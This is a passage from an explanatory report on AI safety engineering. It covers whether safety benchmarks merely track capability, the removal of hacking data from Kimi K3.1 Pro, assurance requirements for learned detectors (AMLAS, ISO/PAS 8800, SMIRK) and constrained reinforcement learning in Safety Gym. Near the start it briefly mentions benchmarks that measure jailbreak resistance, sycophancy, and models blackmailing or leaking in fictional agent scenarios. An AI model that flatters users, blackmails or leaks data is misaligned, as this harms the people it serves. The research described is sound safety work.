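| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get around its refusals | −31.4% |
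| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity part | Lacks knowledge that is useful for attacks | −86.0% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely correlated with general ability. Two of these, ETHICS and TruthfulQA, follow general ability about as closely as mathematics scores on the SAT follow those on the ACT, another American college admission test (a correlation of 81.5 percent). A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher score as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing". In functional safety terms, such a benchmark comes close to measuring performance instead of safety.

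The measured correlation between calibration and accuracy can depend heavily on the formula used for calibration. A calibrated model is right about 70 percent of the time when its stated confidence is 70 percent. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy because it also improves when a model is right more often. A measure that excluded this effect had a correlation of only 20.1 percent.

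Later studies tested models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Models with more general knowledge tended to do better at customer service tasks, with a correlation of 0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1, but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Knowledge was almost unrelated to how well models resisted jailbreaks (0.08). Adding newer models changed the two safety correlations to −0.16 and 0.34, so neither relationship is well established.

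Some safety scores also reward incompetence. AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks in the study, counts a harmful task as safely handled if the model tries it and fails. Llama 3.1 8B scored best of the 18 models on AgentHarm but was one of the weakest in a test of scientific knowledge.

Other results are mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general quality. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which uses scenarios about human rights in everyday life, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but slightly lower on avoiding harm. However, *LPS-Bench* (2026), which left out failed runs so that incompetence would not count as safety, found that agents operating a computer were generally safer if they were better at following instructions.

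A low correlation between safety and ability across models does not show that the two are separate inside any one model. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety between developers, possibly because some developers put more work into safety training. Two behaviours could share most of their weights in every model and still show no correlation across models. The fine-tuning experiments are better evidence because they measure the same model before and after a change.

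### Leaving hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers can also try to separate abilities by leaving out some training data. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026 as a model that anyone would be able to download and run. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot had noticed its models getting better at exploiting software flaws as it extended their training. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

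Moonshot then tested the removal's effect using recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, the released model solved 81 percent, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The removal doubled the share of unsolved tasks from 9.5 to 19 percent, but about five sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3 remained.

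Filtering out the obvious security material did not remove the model's ability to write attacks. The most likely explanation is that writing an attack requires many of the same skills as ordinary programming, such as reading unfamiliar code and working out why a program crashes. A model that learns these skills from harmless tasks can apply them to attacks. The filter may also have missed some security material, and a single comparison is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the released model matched an Anthropic model from June 2026 on three new simulated attack exercises.

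The model apparently remained good at ordinary coding after the removal. The released version scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 with 66.4 percent. But Maier gives no coding score for the version trained without the removal, so it is unclear whether the removal was selective or also reduced coding performance.

### Ways to make separate testing possible again

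The most reliable way to keep two learned functions apart is to put them in separate models. If the warehouse vehicle has one network for detecting people and another for planning routes, retraining the planner cannot change the detector's weights. If the two are also separated in memory and timing, as ordinary programs must be, the detector still gives the same answer to the same image. Mohseni and colleagues likewise suggest dividing a learned component into smaller ones with simpler tasks.

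Even when the detector and planner are separate models, changing the planner may mean that the detector's test results no longer apply. A new planner might take corners more tightly, so that people come into the camera's view later and from a different angle. The developers need to check whether the detector's tests covered such views. Separating the models also doesn't resolve conflicts inside the detector, where recognising black overalls and recognising shelf posts still depend on the same weights. TR 5469 mentions a more thorough solution, which is to change the design so that the learned model no longer influences the risk, for example by using a laser scanner that stops the vehicle for any obstacle.

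Freezing part of a network can give an equally strict separation in some designs. Suppose one set of shared layers extracts features from the camera image, and two small sets of final layers use those features, one to recognise people and the other to recognise forklifts. If the developers freeze everything except the forklift layers, the output for people stays exactly the same for every image, and they do not have to test it again. However, the forklift layers can then use only the features that the shared layers provide. If the developers have to retrain the shared layers to recognise a new type of forklift, they must also repeat the tests for people.

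Separating safety from performance works less well for a chat model, because its refusals and its other answers come from the same output. If developers freeze the weights that matter most for reasoning, as in RPSA, changes to the remaining weights can still alter the reasoning. The constraint in *RefusalGuard* has a similar limitation. After training on mathematics, it preserved refusals much better than ordinary fine-tuning and kept competitive mathematics scores, but developers would still have to test both refusals and mathematics performance. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes a separate safety patch that a company can add to a fine-tuned model without further training. A patch is easier to identify and replace than safety behaviour spread across the network, but it works on a model that someone else has changed, so its effect needs testing on each new version.

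The remaining option is to test everything again after each update. Suppose the hazard analysis lists 50 situations in which the vehicle must recognise a person, and the developers want 95 percent confidence that it misses no more than 1 percent of people in each. The rule from the earlier reliability calculation gives about 300 trials without a miss per situation, or 15,000 in all. If the protective measures were separate, changing one would require only 300 new trials, but every update to a single network requires all 15,000. Developers can run that many trials with recorded images, but repeating tests for failure rates as low as one in 4 million hours is not feasible.

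Updates are hard to avoid because the surroundings change. If the warehouse introduces new uniforms, the detector may need retraining. Under TR 5469, developers should therefore plan for updates from the earliest design stages. Users of chat models often have no such plan. *Safety Direction Adapter* counts about 2,700 published variants of four small models and notes that organisations may reuse such variants without repeating the original safety training.

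Retesting also requires consistent tests, but tests of language models often give inconsistent results. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues found surprisingly large differences in safety results after trivial changes to the fine-tuning procedure (*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, 2025). Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues found that fine-tuned models sometimes answered safety questions with incoherent text, which automated judges could not rate reliably (*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, 2026). They also found that changing the benchmark or the judge could change the conclusion about whether fine-tuning had made a model less safe. A company that retests a model after an update should therefore repeat the fine-tuning several times and read some of the answers itself before attributing a small change in the score to the update.

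## How safety requirements are written for a learned component

Before developers can train a detector to meet the requirement "do not hit a person", they have to turn it into figures they can test, such as how far away the detector must recognise someone and how many people it may miss. Then they need requirements for the pictures it learns from. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, describes a method for this that developers can use in any industry.

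For road vehicles, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually known as ISO/PAS 8800, covers similar topics and supplements ISO 26262. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO 26262 still applies to ordinary software within an AI system, such as a program that prepares the input data. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI model and the AI system as a whole.

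### From a hazard to a detection rate

The warehouse vehicle is allowed at most one dangerous failure in 4 million hours, and ten people an hour step into its path, so it may fail to stop for at most 1 person in 40 million. Showing this for a camera detector alone would take about 120 million encounters without a miss, so the engineers also keep the laser scanner. Suppose the scanner fails to stop the vehicle for 1 person in 100,000. The detector may then miss at most 1 in 400 of the people for whom the scanner fails. About 1,200 encounters without a miss would support that limit.

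These have to be encounters with the kind of people the scanner misses, such as workers who kneel below its beam. A detector that recognises everyone who stands upright but nobody who kneels would do very well in an ordinary test but add almost no protection.

The detector also needs a range. At 1.5 metres per second, the vehicle needs 1.05 metres to stop. If the engineers want ten images of a person before the vehicle has to brake, and the camera takes ten a second, they have to add the 1.5 metres the vehicle travels in that second. They might round the total of 2.55 metres up to 3. The requirement could then read, "When a person whom the scanner misses is in the path within 3 metres, the detector shall recognise them in time to stop in at least 399 of 400 encounters, at up to 1.5 metres per second, on a dry floor and with the aisle lights on."

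In AMLAS, a requirement at this stage does not depend on the technology that will meet it. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the derivation with a car that must recognise stop signs. Engineers start from how many signs a careful and competent driver might miss in 1,000 miles and how many signs there are over that distance. The car's top speed and worst-case braking determine the range at which it must detect a sign, and the camera's frame rate determines how many chances the detector gets to find it. In the example, the detector must find the sign in 95 percent of images in which one is within 80 metres, and it must keep false detections to less than 1 percent of images.

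*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* follows AMLAS all the way down for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a simulator:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Whole system | Brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| Learned component | Recognise the pedestrian when the radar measures less than four seconds to a collision |
| Miss rate | Miss the pedestrian in at most 7% of images within 50 metres |
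| Repeated misses | In 99% of sequences of five images, miss the pedestrian in at most one |
| Operating conditions | Country road, clear daylight, up to 70 km/h, at most one pedestrian and no other traffic |
| Data | Pedestrians at distances from 10 to 100 metres, from all angles, standing still or moving at up to 15 km/h |

At 70 kilometres per hour, a car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which is consistent with the 80-metre range in several of SMIRK's other requirements. The developers limited the system to upright pedestrians, so it is not designed for someone sitting or lying on the road.

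### Where the figures come from

Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers derive a learned component's requirements from several sources. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists these sources as the component's intended function, the safety requirements assigned to it, the inputs it may receive, the safety properties it should have, the results of safety analyses, and weaknesses that appear in operation. Because of these weaknesses, developers may have to rewrite the requirements after the vehicle goes into service.

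*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already turned the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper says this has not been done for cars that drive themselves under certain conditions and hand control back to the driver when they reach their limits.

SMIRK gives some support to this objection. Its developers took their accuracy target of 93 percent from an example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked in a feasibility analysis and system tests that it was good enough for SMIRK. These checks are evidence that the braking system works in the simulator with such a detector, but they do not connect the 93 percent to a tolerable number of accidents.

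Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, started from a failure rate. Their example is a system that keeps a car in its lane on a motorway, with the requirement that the car leaves the safe area less than once in 100 million hours. They calculated that the car's estimate of its sideways position may be off by more than 0.66 metres for at most 143 images in a row. They then used a cautious model, in which errors tend to persist, to derive a minimum accuracy of 97.3 percent for the learned lane detector.

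However, they set the requirement at 88.9 percent, which allows four times as many errors. They justified the lower figure by citing other safeguards in the car and validation results. Those may be good reasons, but the final number then depends on engineering judgement as well as on the top-level failure rate. Paterson and colleagues still consider the choice of precise measures for such requirements an open question.

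### Misses that happen together

A miss rate per image says little about how often a vehicle will fail to notice a person. Suppose the warehouse detector misses people in 5 percent of images and gets ten images per encounter. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing someone in all ten is

0.05¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹³,

or about one in ten trillion. If the misses always coincide, it is 5 percent.

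The same problem arises when engineers work backwards from the limit of 1 in 400 encounters. If misses were independent, the detector could miss people in 55 percent of images and still meet the limit. If misses always coincided, it could miss them in at most 0.25 percent of images.

Real detectors are likely to lie between these extremes. Let *c* be the share of encounters in which the detector cannot recognise the person at all, and let it miss people independently with probability *q* per image in the others. The probability of missing someone in all ten images is then

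*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*¹⁰.

If *c* is 1 in 1,000 and *q* is 4.9 percent, the average miss rate is still 5 percent. But the vehicle now fails to notice 1 person in 1,000, or one every 100 hours. Almost all of these failures come from *c*, though *c* adds only 0.1 percentage points to the average miss rate.

SMIRK's tests show how strongly misses can cluster. Within 80 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian in 173 of about 101,500 images, or 0.17 percent. If these misses were independent, about 0.003 percent of five-image sequences would contain more than one. The actual share was 0.24 percent, about 80 times as high. A likely reason is that images taken a tenth of a second apart are almost the same, so a pedestrian partly hidden in one is usually partly hidden in the next.

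The detector still easily met its requirement for repeated misses. But the test images were simulated in ideal weather, so the factor of 80 may not hold on a real road, where glare or a dirty lens can affect many images in a row.

In the lane-keeping example, the whole risk depends on errors clustering in consecutive images. Even at 88.9 percent accuracy, independent errors would practically never produce 143 wrong images in a row. Shahbeigi and colleagues assumed the rate at which errors persist rather than measuring it. They treat errors that a particular input always causes as a separate problem. Developers have to find and remove these errors because no probability target can make them acceptable.

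Engineers can avoid some of this uncertainty by setting the limit per encounter and testing it with separate encounters. The 1,200 encounters in the warehouse test should therefore involve different people, places and times.

### Why average accuracy can hide dangerous misses

An average also treats a person at the far end of the aisle like one just in front of the vehicle. Suppose a company tests two detectors in 10,000 encounters, of which 1,000 are within 3 metres:

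| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed within 3 metres (1,000 encounters) | 50 | 2 |
| Missed beyond 3 metres (9,000 encounters) | 150 | 498 |
| Average miss rate | 2% | 5% |
| Miss rate if a distant encounter counts one hundredth | 4.7% | 0.6% |

Detector A has the better average, but it misses 5 percent of the people the vehicle must stop for, while detector B misses only 0.2 percent. Giving distant encounters a weight of one hundredth ranks B above A. The developers have to justify such weights with the hazard analysis, since different weights could rank A first again.

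The weights may also have to depend on where the person is, since Shahbeigi and colleagues note that missing a pedestrian on the pavement may carry little risk.

SMIRK's test results, split by distance, show the same effect on a smaller scale:

| Distance to the pedestrian | Images | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 metres | 58,050 | 173 | 0.30% |
| 50 to 80 metres | 43,443 | 0 | 0% |
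| Over 80 metres | 33,646 | 18 | 0.05% |
| All distances | 135,139 | 191 | 0.14% |

The detector missed nearby pedestrians about twice as often as the average suggests, even though people look largest at close range. The difference did not matter here because the miss rate was far below the limit of 7 percent, but it could matter in a system with a stricter limit.

Under standard measures, a useful detection can also count as an error. A detection is normally correct only if the box the software draws around the person overlaps enough with the correct box. With a filter for unfamiliar images switched on, SMIRK's detector had 13 detections within 80 metres that were counted as false, but all 13 were real pedestrians with badly drawn boxes. Braking would have been the right response if they had been on a collision course.

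In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues combine the limits on missed signs, false signs and position into one score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. They require developers to show that meeting this threshold also satisfies the three limits. The report TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition) warns that any such measure discards information and can obscure safety problems. It recommends using several measures, such as the number of misclassifications that affect safety. Testing each of the three limits directly would be simpler and make it harder for a good result on one to hide a bad result on another.

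### Specifying part of the behaviour

Developers cannot completely define what a person looks like to a camera, but they can write a partial definition. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) propose that developers first ask whether they need a learned component at all. If detecting any obstacle within 10 metres is enough for safety, developers should specify and program that function without machine learning, using suitable sensors. If the vehicle has to tell pedestrians from other obstacles, it needs a learned component, and developers should write the strongest partial specification they can.

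A partial specification is a rule that holds for every possible input but does not always determine the answer. In Salay and Czarnecki's example of a sufficient condition, any standing figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, properly connected, is a pedestrian. Someone in a wheelchair does not fit the description but is still a pedestrian. A necessary condition instead rules things out. If every pedestrian is under eight feet tall, anything taller is not a pedestrian, but many shorter things are not pedestrians either.

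Developers can also specify which changes to an image must not affect the answer. If *F* is the detector, *I* an image and *g* such a change, the rule is

*F*(*g*(*I*)) = *F*(*I*) for every image *I*.

For example, *g* might shift the image one pixel to the right or add falling snow. This rule applies to every image the camera could take, not just the limited number of examples in a training set.

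Developers can use such rules to create new training pictures, for example by adding snow to old ones, or to choose a type of network that copes well with shifted images. They can also penalise violations during training and check for them afterwards. In operation, a simple program can reject any answer that breaks a rule.

Rules about anatomy are harder to apply than rules about pixels. To check whether a figure has two legs, a program has to recognise legs, and nobody can fully specify those either. A detector that never recognises anyone satisfies every rule that requires its answer to stay the same, so the developers still need examples with correct answers.

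Specifying a learned component is worthwhile partly because many established methods depend on a specification. Salay and Czarnecki calculated how many of the testing methods in ISO 26262 remain usable, weighting each by how strongly the standard recommends it. They found that 97 percent remain usable with a specification, even if nobody understands how the component works inside, but only 52 percent without one, even if the component's workings are easy to understand. With a partial specification, the figure is presumably somewhere in between.

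### Requirements on the data

The detector has to learn from examples whatever the developers cannot specify. AMLAS therefore sets four kinds of requirement on the data, which must be relevant to the place where the machine will work, complete enough to cover its conditions, balanced between different cases, and accurately labelled. In the stop-sign example, the pictures come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the developers remove signs that British roads do not have from the data. They also find too few pictures of heavy rain and add artificial ones.

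A balanced dataset can contain unequal numbers of examples. Salay and Czarnecki recommend including more examples of high-risk situations, so that the detector makes fewer errors where errors do the most harm. For the warehouse, kneeling workers could make up a much larger share of the pictures than of real encounters.

TR 5469 gives four tests for comparing the data with the hazard analysis. Applied to the kneeling worker, they look like this:

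| Test | What the developers check |
|---|---|
| Does every hazardous scenario appear in the data? | There are pictures of kneeling workers |
| Do the data cover its reasonable variations? | The workers are near and far away, in bright and dim aisles, in vests and in black overalls |
| Are there enough sufficiently different examples? | The pictures show many workers and aisles, rather than 500 images from one video |
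| Are the results stable under small changes? | The detector still recognises a worker who turns slightly or stands under a flickering lamp |

A large set of images can easily lack diversity. SMIRK's 135,139 test images of pedestrians show only two simulated people, each crossing or walking along the road in the same 616 ways. The developers kept three others, including the only child simulated, for the final verification.

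Covering every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. For the complete braking system, SMIRK's developers identified 2,430 combinations of factors such as the pedestrian's appearance, the crossing angle and the car's speed. They selected 25, intending to include every pair of values at least once. But six appearances and five angles make 30 pairs, so 25 scenarios cannot include them all. Even a complete set of pairs could miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as when a child runs diagonally in front of a fast car.

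Test data must also be separate from training data. SMIRK's developers put all images from the same video in the same set, because nearly identical images in both sets would have made the detector look better than it was. TR 5469 suggests that a separate team or organisation could carry out the tests.

AMLAS goes further for the final verification, where the data should contain many difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. These cases help reveal weaknesses, but the failure rate on them is not an estimate of the failure rate in service. To support the limit of 1 in 400, the warehouse developers need a second dataset that reflects how often each situation occurs among the people the scanner misses.

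### The assurance case

An assurance case, or safety case, connects all this evidence to a claim about safety. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) quotes an international standard that defines it as a "reasoned, auditable artefact" containing an argument, its evidence and its explicit assumptions.

The top claim for the warehouse detector would be that it meets its safety requirements in this warehouse. To support it, the developers have to argue that 1 in 400 is strict enough, which depends on the assumption that the scanner misses only 1 person in 100,000. They also have to show that the data pass the four tests, that the trained detector met the limit in 1,200 separate encounters, and that it performs as well on the vehicle as it did in the laboratory. Performance on the vehicle needs its own evidence because developers often store a network's weights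 less precisely to fit the network onto a small computer, which can make it less accurate. Paterson and colleagues therefore have developers repeat the verification on the computer the machine will use.

If someone later finds that the scanner misses 1 person in 10,000, the assurance case shows which claims are affected. The detector's limit would have to fall from 1 in 400 to 1 in 4,000, and the developers would need 12,000 encounters instead of 1,200.

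Schnitzer and colleagues build their assurance cases from a list of known weaknesses of AI, such as wrong labels or poor performance in bad weather. Developers turn each weakness into requirements that they can check with a yes or no. A driverless regional train might need a requirement about heavy rain, but a vehicle that stays inside a factory would not. Where a requirement cannot be numerical, developers might, for example, require a certain number of independent experts to approve the choice of model. Schnitzer and colleagues caution that a fixed threshold for one component can create false confidence if nobody knows how it affects the whole system.

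Assurance cases take a lot of work. AMLAS calls for 34 items, from the system description to the test results, and the assurance case for SMIRK required all of them even though it covered only a single pedestrian on an empty road in daylight. Developers have also applied AMLAS to a system that recommends treatment for sepsis and to one that detects wildfires. According to Paterson and colleagues, the published studies give some evidence that the method can be used in various sectors. Finding out whether it reduces accidents would require comparing systems in service.

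### When the world differs from the test data

All these figures depend on how closely the test data match real operating conditions. If the warehouse introduces grey uniforms that blend into the floor, 1,200 successful encounters with workers in blue are weak evidence of how the component will handle workers in grey. Salay and Czarnecki point out that a training set is not guaranteed to be representative, and that dangerous situations are often too rare to appear in it in large numbers. Schnitzer and colleagues add that researchers still do not know how detailed a description of the operating conditions has to be, and that a cautious approach would need an impractical number of test samples.

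Developers have much less to prove if they restrict the conditions in which the vehicle operates, for example to lit aisles where people wear uniforms that the developers have tested. Shahbeigi and colleagues suggest starting with a narrow set of conditions, such as sunshine, then adding others, such as rain, one at a time, and tying each requirement to the conditions it covers. Such restrictions make the vehicle less useful, since one limited to lit aisles cannot work when the lights are off.

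The vehicle also has to detect when it leaves the permitted conditions. A light sensor can identify a dark aisle, but unfamiliar clothing is much harder to detect. SMIRK uses a second network that compresses and reconstructs each image. A poor reconstruction suggests the image is unlike the training data. Within 80 metres, this filter reduced false detections from 444 to 13, but it also rejected 20 correct pedestrian detections. The developers switched it off for objects closer than 10 metres because its results there were highly unreliable.

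When SMIRK's filter rejects an image, the car does not brake, because the filter is there to prevent needless braking. The warehouse vehicle could stop when an image is unfamiliar, which would be safer, but it would make fewer deliveries.

Developers can also keep collecting evidence after the vehicle enters service. In the warehouse, they could record every time the scanner stops the vehicle for a person the camera did not recognise. A vehicle that works 4,000 hours a year has about 40,000 encounters, so a small fleet would soon reveal a problem with grey uniforms without anyone being hurt. But the limit of 1 in 400 applies to people the scanner misses, and these records would not include them. The developers would still need staged trials with kneeling workers, or a third sensor.

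TR 5469 advises developers to consider intervening if monitoring shows that the assumptions behind the safety claim no longer hold. ISO/PAS 8800 has sections on collecting field data, periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument, and retraining and re-approving a model. None of these measures protects the first person exposed to a new hazard, which is a reason to deploy the system under restricted conditions at first and widen them gradually.

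Monitoring can also show that the requirements were incomplete. Paterson and colleagues describe a system, in clinical use and undergoing trials, that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. Its deployment revealed a hazard missing from the original analysis. The system could correctly identify cancer in a sample but mark too little of the affected tissue, an error that a test counting only correct diagnoses would have missed.

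## How training can treat safety as a constraint apart from reward

The warehouse vehicle's detector learns from labelled pictures, but its route planner can learn from the vehicle's own driving, through reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries actions and receives a number, called the reward, for the results. Training gradually changes the program's way of choosing actions, called its policy, so that it collects more reward.

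If the planner earns a reward only for deliveries, it has no reason to keep its distance from people. In *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), then at OpenAI, argue that developers should specify safety separately from the task, as a limit that the policy has to respect. They argue against the more obvious remedy of subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the planner comes too close to someone.

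They support this position with engineering practice, citing a textbook on safety-critical systems and NASA's general safety requirements. In that tradition, making a system safe means keeping it out of circumstances that lead to harm, which is naturally expressed as a limit. They add that safety requirements usually have a saturation point. If the vehicle always passes people at a distance of two metres, increasing that to three doesn't make it meaningfully safer, but another delivery still has value.

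### Two arguments against a single penalised reward

Suppose the planner could learn to drive in one of three styles, and the company wants at most two close passes an hour:

| Driving style | Deliveries per hour | Close passes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 42 | 8 |
| Medium | 40 | 2 |
| Slow | 34 | 0 |

The planner earns one point per delivery and loses a fixed penalty for each close pass. With a penalty of 0.1, the fast style scores 41.2 and the medium style 39.8, so the planner learns to drive fast. With a penalty of 5, the slow style scores highest, with 34 points to the medium style's 30. Any penalty between a third of a point and three points produces the medium style that the company wants. But the developers cannot calculate that range before training, because they don't have the table until training has produced the styles.

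Ray and colleagues' first argument is that nobody can convert a safety target into the right penalty and check it before training. If the penalty is too small, the policy is unsafe, and if it is too large, the program may learn nothing useful.

Ray and colleagues' second argument is that a fixed penalty shapes the policy that training ends with, but even a perfectly chosen one does not stop the planner from driving into people while it is still learning. This hardly matters in a simulator, but they expected the difficulty of simulating human behaviour to push developers towards training in the real world.

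### A penalty that adjusts itself

The usual way to state the problem is a constrained Markov decision process, a formalism that Ray and colleagues take from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Training looks for the policy π that solves

maximise *J*ᵣ(π) subject to *J*ᵢ(π) ≤ *d*ᵢ for every constraint *i*.

*J*ᵣ is the average total reward. Each *J*ᵢ is the average total of a separate cost, such as the number of close passes, and *d*ᵢ is the limit on that cost. The company can set the limit directly, in units it understands, and can add a second constraint, such as a limit on how often the load tips over.

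Many training methods enforce such limits with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as a penalty that adjusts itself. With a single cost *J*, the policy tries to maximise *J*ᵣ − λ(*J* − *d*). After each round of training, the method changes the penalty to

λ + η(*J* − *d*), or zero if this is negative,

where η is a step size. The penalty rises when the cost is above its limit and falls when the cost is below it.

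In the warehouse example, suppose λ starts at 0 and η is 0.05. In the first round the planner drives fast and makes eight close passes an hour, six over the limit, so λ rises to 0.3. The fast style still scores higher than the medium style, 39.6 to 39.4, so λ rises again to 0.6. The medium style then scores higher, 38.8 to 37.2. It makes exactly two close passes an hour, which meets the limit, so λ stays at 0.6.

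The method deals with the first argument, since the company states the limit and training finds the penalty. It deals with the second only partly, because the vehicle drove too fast for two rounds before the penalty was high enough. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that standard methods which learn only from fresh experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them.

### The Safety Gym experiments

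To compare methods, Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym, a collection of simulated environments. It has three robots: a simple one called Point, a wheeled Car and a four-legged Doggo. The three tasks are reaching a goal, pressing the correct button and pushing a box to a goal. Hazards include forbidden zones, fragile vases and moving objects called gremlins. Each combination of robot and task comes with two levels of crowding, making 18 environments. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so a robot cannot memorise a safe route.

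An episode lasts 1,000 steps. Each step with an unsafe contact costs 1, and the limit is an average cost of 25 per episode. Ray and colleagues tested two algorithms that ignore the cost, PPO and TRPO, and versions of both with a Lagrange multiplier. They also tested Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which calculates a new penalty from scratch at every update. The table gives averages over all 18 environments, relative to PPO:

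| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above the limit after training | Cost per step during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with Lagrange multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with Lagrange multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The multiplier removed nearly all of the excess cost, but it also removed between two thirds and three quarters of the reward. CPO kept much more of the reward but left more than half of the excess cost. The remaining cost surprised Ray and colleagues, because CPO tries to satisfy the constraint at every update, and it contradicted an earlier paper that Achiam co-wrote. They attributed the result to approximation errors in CPO's calculations. They had also left out a failure predictor that the earlier paper used, tuned the algorithms by hand and trained each one only three times per environment,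 so the comparison does not settle how well CPO can perform.

Doggo's results show why the cost has to be read together with the reward. The robot learned to walk and complete its tasks when trained without a constraint, but earned at most 5 percent of PPO's reward when trained with a multiplier. A robot that hardly moves has few chances to hit anything, so its low cost is weak evidence that it can walk safely.

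### What later benchmarks found

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) published a successor, *Safety-Gymnasium*, which many later studies use. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a much faster benchmark, *CRAX*, and used it to test constrained methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, again with a cost limit of 25. The table shows some of their results, including a method that simply subtracts the cost from the reward:

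| Method | Tasks within the limit, level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Highest safe reward (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring the cost | 25% | 12% | 0% | 2 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 88% | 38% | 25% | 1 |
| PPO with Lagrange multiplier | 88% | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 75% | 88% | 88% | 6 |
| P3O | 62% | 75% | 75% | 8 |

The fixed penalty did as well as the multiplier on the easy tasks and much worse on the hard ones, which supports the first argument from 2019. A penalty that suits one environment can be too weak for another. But the multiplier's safety record again came with low rewards, and no method was best throughout.

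The rankings are fragile. Tomilin and colleagues found that the margin of error on a final score was about 40 percent of the score with three training runs, the number used in 2019, and 22 percent with five. Changing one general training setting more than doubled the reward of three methods on a box-pushing task, enough for them to overtake FOCOPS.

When the robots had to learn from camera images, no method, constrained or not, learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks. On the other three, the constrained methods lost reward without reliably staying within the limit. These failures matter for vehicles that depend on cameras. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) adds that many benchmark environments leave out the complexity of industrial problems, so good results on them may not carry over to a real plant.

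### Average cost and safety integrity

A limit on average cost resembles a safety integrity level, since both quantify how much failure is acceptable. But a limit of 1 allows a policy to run 99 episodes at zero cost and incur a cost of 100 in the next, because the average is then 1. *SteinGate* (2026) makes the same objection, that a policy can balance rare catastrophes against many safe runs.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured this effect in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*. They trained five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium and looked at the worst tenth of episodes. On one task, CPO had an average cost of 19, below the limit of 25, but its worst episodes averaged 139. Across the three tasks, costs in the worst tenth were 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit, although most of the policies also exceeded the limit on average.

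Integrity levels are also averages, and they also permit rare disasters. The reactor trip may fail on 2 in 1,000 demands, and each of those failures may end in an explosion. The important difference is what the number counts and how it was chosen. The trip's figure counts one kind of dangerous failure, and engineers derived it from how many explosions the company can tolerate. A cost of 100 might represent a hundred brief visits to a forbidden zone or one crash, depending on the cost function, and the limit of 25 did not come from a hazard analysis. If the warehouse vehicle made ten decisions a second, that limit would allow 900 unsafe moments an hour.

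Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that no positive cost limit makes sense when any violation would be catastrophic, so they set the limit to zero. Functional safety standards are less strict, because they accept some risk as tolerable. With a zero limit, the penalty set by the Lagrange multiplier can rise but never fall, because the cost is never negative. A few early accidents may therefore leave the policy too cautious to do its job.

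Wagner and colleagues compared their method with ten others on seven tasks. On the four that involved reaching goals or pushing boxes, no method completed more than 93 percent of its episodes without a violation, and the one that reached 93 percent earned a negative reward. They recommend additional safeguards when such a policy is used.

Even when the limit is right, it is hard to measure whether a planner meets it. As with the short tests discussed earlier, a planner that is hundreds of times too dangerous can easily complete a training round of 1,000 simulated hours without a collision, in which case the method does not raise the penalty.

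Developers can constrain events more frequent than collisions, such as close passes, which gives the system more examples to learn from. They then have to show how the number of close passes relates to the number of collisions.

### Limits on chance, on the worst cases and on each state

Researchers have proposed several stricter kinds of constraint. This is how they judge the policy with 99 clean episodes and one that costs 100:

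| Constraint | Result |
|---|---|
| The average cost is at most 1 | Met |
| At most 1% of episodes cost more than 1 | Met |
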